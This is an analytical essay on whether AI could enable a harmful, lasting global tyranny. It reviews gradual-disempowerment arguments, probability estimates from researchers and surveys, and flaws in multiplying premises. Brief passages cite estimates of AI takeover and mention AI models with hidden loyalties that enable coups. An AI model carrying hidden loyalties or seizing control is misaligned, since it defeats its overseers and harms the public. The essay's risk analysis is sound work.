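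The same four economists later found, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. Similar methods of control could spread to many countries this way without conquest, but buying cameras from China does not put a government under Chinese rule.

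*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines whether relying on AI chatbots leads people to distorted beliefs about reality or to value judgments that are not really their own. It treats deferring to AI as harmless in itself, as when someone lets a chatbot plan a holiday. But if citizens based their political opinions on distorted beliefs or on values that were not their own, they could still vote, but voting would lose much of its purpose. The paper describes the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and pervasive than anything it studies, so its findings are only indirect evidence for their argument.

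### Harm may arrive before the benefits

Jones, one of the economists who expect weak links to slow growth, observes that these links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one link. His example is a criminal who uses an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

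Suppose a country relies on 20 essential systems, such as its payment network and power grid, and attackers have a 2% chance of disabling each one in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is about a third. AI that raised the attackers' chances slightly could therefore cause a crisis while still adding almost nothing to national income.

Jones is describing misuse rather than harmful rule, but a government might respond to such an attack with emergency powers and keep them afterwards, particularly if it already owned the surveillance equipment. A ruler could also exploit weak links directly. Someone who cannot use the payment system cannot easily rent a flat, buy a train ticket or organise a protest, so controlling that system would give the ruler power over almost everything a person does.

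Weak links also protect people, which is a problem for the gradual argument. If machines do everything except maintain the power grid, the engineers who maintain it can stop the whole economy by striking. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks like this could keep human labour valuable for many decades. So governments may become able to suppress protest long before they can do without workers. In the meantime they would look like today's autocracies with better policing, and would still need a population healthy and willing enough to work.

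### Would people let it happen?

Slow change gives people time to react. According to Princeton's (2026) summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, a 75-year delay before explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political problems and the existential risks of AI. Seventy-five years would include 18 or 19 American presidential elections. Voters would therefore have far more opportunity to respond than in a takeover lasting a few days, provided that they recognise the problem while their votes still matter.

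Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people almost as spectators. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. The jobs now at risk include those of many skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

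Jedlička also expects politics to change more abruptly than technology. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could cause an upheaval before any such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

He is right that a long, quiet decline is unlikely. But resistance can fail or provoke a crackdown. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. In China, unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition. Resistance therefore looks like a better safeguard in countries where protesters can still win elections and lawsuits.

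People might also keep their political rights after losing their economic importance. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. This is a strong but imperfect counterexample to the idea that states look after only those who are useful to them. Most pensioners used to work and most workers expect to become pensioners, so the two groups share interests.

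Alaska has tested something closer to a life on AI dividends. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Voters were furious, and Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. They elected a candidate who had promised full payments, but the state has mostly paid less than the old formula required, so their votes punished a politician without securing the money.

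### From many autocracies to one order

Even if AI helped autocrats everywhere, 100 separate dictatorships would not be a single global order, because they would have different rulers and conflicting interests. Some might shelter one another's exiles, and a few might fight wars that brought regimes down. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of human influence as "global and permanent", but the mechanisms they propose work mainly within countries.

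Jedlička doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to have the same effect everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. He expects these differences to produce different futures. If he is right, people in a badly affected country could see a better alternative abroad, which has helped undermine past tyrannies.

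Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that competition pushes all states in the same direction. A government that insists on human generals and officials may fear losing to one that does not. Rivalry between states could therefore make unaccountable government more common, even though it makes a single world ruler less likely. But this would produce a set of similar regimes, and something else would have to unite them.

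A harmful global order could arise without a rapid takeoff if other countries came to depend on those that host the AI companies, or if autocrats agreed to share surveillance data and return each other's dissidents. Such a pact could leave a dissident with nowhere safe to go, even if no single authority ruled the world. But it would be fragile, because each member could gain by sheltering people who might overthrow its rivals.

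The slow version therefore changes the original argument as follows:

| Original premise | What the slow version needs |
|---|---|
| AI goes through a rapid takeoff | No takeoff, but AI must eventually do nearly all the work that governments and companies now need from people |
| One actor is far ahead of the rest | Nothing |
| The leader turns its advantage into world rule | People lose their hold on their own governments, and those governments come under one authority or act together |
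| The rule is harmful and unaccountable | The same, although people could lose their influence and still live well |
| The rule lasts | The same, which is harder to achieve while the regimes have rivals |

Without a rapid takeoff, a single world ruler is therefore much less likely, but the chance that AI will help autocrats keep power at home is about the same.

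## How likely do people who have estimated it think it is?

Published estimates run from 5% to more than 50%, but they describe different events. One covers any outcome in which a tiny group controls the future, even if it rules well, while another covers only a worldwide tyranny that lasts a thousand years.

People who work on the subject disagree about which outcomes to count. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing a guide from 80,000 Hours, some worry about rule by one person or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some think the head of an AI company is most likely to take such power, and others think a head of state is.

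### Fewer than 25 people in control

The most detailed estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), a post for the research group Forethought by a writer who uses the name nonplus. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

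The second assumption excludes rule by AI, and both assumptions make the 23% figure higher than an unconditional estimate would be. If someone thinks there is a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that alignment is solved if it comes, the chance that both conditions hold and a tiny group then takes control is about 8% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23).

This event is not quite the same as a harmful global order, since it would include rule by 20 benevolent people but not by a cruel council of 30. China's Politburo, which had 24 members when its current term began in 2022, would narrowly qualify if it came to control the world.

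Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of the 23%. The two most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI and that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which only company leaders take power add up to about 8%. nonplus puts this figure lower because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

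That ranking is easier to defend than the percentages, since governments, unlike companies, already have armies. The route through an autocracy looks unlikely for now, because American firms have far more computing power for AI than Chinese ones. But the estimate covers a whole century, and that lead could disappear within a few decades.

The post gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose contradictions in someone's opinions, but it adds no evidence about how presidents or generals will behave.

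Splitting an event into routes can also raise the total estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking students to estimate the chances that a randomly chosen American had died of various causes. The students put natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so listing the causes made the estimate more accurate. With a rare event, a list of vivid routes could just as easily push an estimate far above the true figure.

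### Caplan's thousand-year tyranny

Bryan Caplan's 5% is the best-known older estimate, and its criteria are much stricter. In the passage that Econlib reprinted, he estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The figure is unconditional, so it already accounts for the chance that the necessary technology never appears.

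If the risk were the same in every century, 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% per century. The 8% worked out from Forethought's figure is 16 times that, but the 8% includes regimes that Caplan's definition leaves out.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Caplan showed how much his answer depended on world government. He put the risk at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it fell to one. He called these estimates guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows that he was mainly worried about the loss of foreign rivals, and AI played little part in his reasoning.

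In the introduction to a later interview, 80,000 Hours described Caplan as sceptical that AI will bring extreme, rapid changes. A reader who accepts his account of why tyrannies fall but expects much more from AI than he does should therefore give an estimate above 5%.

### Higher estimates of other events

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at perhaps 50%. He gave the estimate in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with ECPS, a European research centre on populism. An intelligence explosion is close to the first premise of the argument about global rule. His figure is not an estimate of a coup or of world rule, because an explosion could still leave several companies level with one another.

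In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better.

The highest estimate of tyranny comes from a forum post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, which gives a probability above 50% that the world is on course for stable autocracy by default. In its simulation, the time for preventing autocracy runs out around 2027. That date depends on AI replacing workers faster than voters and legislators can respond, which is hard to reconcile with the slow spread of AI through American firms. The author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways and invites criticism of the model's assumptions.

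### What the surveys asked

Surveys draw on many more people, but no large survey seems to have asked for the probability of harmful global rule. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) came closest among the early ones. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such machines an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow, but not through a rapid takeoff.

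On average, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. The answers depended heavily on who was asked. The average estimate for "extremely bad" was 18% overall, but only 8% among respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers. "Bad" could mean mass unemployment, extinction or tyranny, so the total can't be used to work out a figure for tyranny alone.

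In a poll published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the researchers, 29% said likely or quite likely, 21% said about even, and 50% said unlikely or quite unlikely. They answered several years before ChatGPT existed, so the poll is useful mainly as a record of what specialists believed then.

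Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, asked about authoritarian rule in a much larger survey in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Even more, 86%, said the same of false information, such as fake videos.

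However, how concerned a researcher is doesn't show how likely they think the outcome is. They could be extremely concerned about a 2% chance of something terrible, or about a near-certainty that a few existing dictators will buy better surveillance cameras. The question also covered rulers who control only their own countries, and some rulers already use AI to help them do that.

In the same survey, experts' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this an even chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and they gave that an even chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. If experts are this inconsistent about their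 own field, their opinions on coups and world government deserve even less weight.

A newer panel includes people who study AI's risks as well as people who build AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' answers. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and about 47% listed the loss of human agency and autonomy among their areas of expertise.

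Such a panel knows the arguments well, but many of its members probably chose this work because they already considered the risks serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 79% of the members whose region was recorded were in North America or Europe, and five were in Africa or Latin America. Only nine members worked at leading AI companies. The panel is therefore a narrow selection of the people who would live under global rule. A priority ranking also does not give a probability, because experts may rank a less likely risk first if it would do more harm.

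### Multiplying the premises

Without a direct estimate, a reader can assign probabilities to the premises and multiply them. The table below shows figures that two imaginary readers might give. Each probability assumes that the premises in the earlier rows are true.

| Premise | Doubtful reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| There is a rapid takeoff | 30% | 70% |
| One actor gets far ahead of everyone else | 20% | 40% |
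| It turns its lead into rule over the world | 50% | 70% |
| That rule is harmful and unaccountable | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 1.5% | about 12% |

The two readers' results differ by a factor of eight, although their answers to any one question differ by little more than a factor of two. Neither result includes the fifth premise, that the rule lasts. If both readers put the chance of that at 50%, their results fall to about 0.75% and 6%.

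In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published an estimate of the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each between 40% and 95%, and got about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Among reviewers who considered the same premises, David Thorstad estimated 0.00002% and Daniel Kokotajlo about 65%.

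Multiplication gives the right answer only if each premise's probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. People often judge each premise separately, which can produce a serious error when the premises share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research has severe hidden bottlenecks. If it doesn't, each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true. If it does, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. But the chance that all four hold is about 33%, because they tend to be true together.

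The forecaster Nate Silver made an estimate of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, the method had a flaw, because a candidate who has survived five stages has shown he is unusually good at surviving them. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

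The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. A very rapid takeoff makes a wide lead more likely, but it might frighten rival governments into sabotaging the leader before it could use that lead. No general rule, such as "raise the result because the premises are correlated", can therefore correct for the dependence between premises.

The product of the four premises' probabilities also covers only one route to harmful global rule. The doubtful reader thinks there is a 70% chance of no rapid takeoff. If a harmful global order has a 5% chance of arising gradually in that case, this adds 3.5 percentage points to the 1.5% from the original argument, for a total of 5%. The premises leave out other routes too, such as a takeoff with no clear winner, after which several governments divide the world among themselves. A small product is therefore good evidence against one route, but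 much weaker evidence that people will keep their freedom.

### Does an unlikely disaster deserve priority?

People who want more work on the problem usually argue that it is severe and that few people are working on it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that unchecked rulers could commit atrocities and use their advantage in AI to secure their regime, so the harm could last a very long time. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people trying to reduce this risk, and even fewer doing so full time.

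Dean Ball writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that his team at OpenAI is founded on the idea that concentrated power is the largest category of AI risk in the long run. In a comment on the forum post about the 80,000 Hours guide, a grantmaker at Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote that this risk seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover. Neither text gives a probability.

Caplan worked through the arithmetic of such arguments in 2008. If a human life is worth $10 million, exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating that risk would be worth $70,000, which he considered good value for a couple of months' research. But he thought no sensible person would lose sleep over a one-in-a-million threat, and told readers who feared for their future because of his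 chapter that they were taking him too seriously. A commenter objected that the end of civilisation would also prevent a future that might last billions of years.

A large risk is only worth working on if someone can reduce it. *Stable totalitarianism* says progress looks hard because individuals can rarely influence the events that bring such regimes down, but it describes a few promising measures. Preventing an AI-assisted coup may be more practical than overthrowing an established dictator, since legislators can write rules for military AI and companies can test their models for hidden loyalties before anyone tries to seize power.

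Another commenter on the forum post doubts that such a ruler would do much harm. He argues that people soon tire of having more for themselves, so someone who controlled whole galaxies would have plenty left for others. He also thinks that trade between people with different values could prevent the worst outcomes using few resources. His first argument may apply to a ruler who wants comfort, but it applies less to one who wants obedience or revenge. Such a ruler would also have no need to trade with people who could not refuse him.

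A more basic objection is that huge stakes can make any probability look important. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people will live under tyranny for a million years. The expected harm is eight billion years of life under tyranny, or one year for everyone alive today. If someone then suggests that the tyranny could last a trillion years, the expected harm becomes a million times larger, although nobody has learned anything about whether it will happen. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward the next day. However little the man believes him, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

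One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but a one-in-a-million risk ignored every day for 30 years adds up to a risk of about 1%. Another is to set a limit on how bad any outcome can count as. That stops the stranger's trick, but it also means that, beyond some point, more victims hardly make an outcome count as worse.

Most of these estimates are well above any such threshold. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 1.5%, and a real 12% chance of worldwide tyranny would be one of the gravest dangers anyone has faced. Pascal's problem arises more clearly for a single donation or research paper, which might have a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the outcome.

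The greater weakness is that the estimates rest on so little evidence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title uses the slang for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause catastrophe, criticises "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Its two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones. They would instead examine how a disaster could actually happen, and they expect the new risks to resemble old ones much more than people generally admit. They also complain that fear of AI acting on its own has drawn attention away from what people might do with it.

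This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 23% as a measurement. It is a weaker objection to studying AI-assisted tyranny, because heads of government have abused new technologies before and it is fairly clear how one could abuse AI. Governments also have to judge the risk even if nobody gives it a number, since a government that spends nothing on preventing a coup is acting as if the risk were negligible.

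The more expensive or risky a precaution is, the better the estimate used to justify it should be. Another of Caplan's commenters pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers, and would want expensive equipment only after finding a real threat. Checking AI models for hidden loyalties before an army installs them is similarly cheap, and would be sensible whether the risk is 12% or 0.1%. A permanent world authority to control AI would be far more expensive, and Caplan warned that uniting the world against exaggerated dangers could lead to totalitarianism. Anyone who proposes such an authority needs to show that the danger from AI is greater than the danger from the authority, and no existing estimate is good enough to show that.
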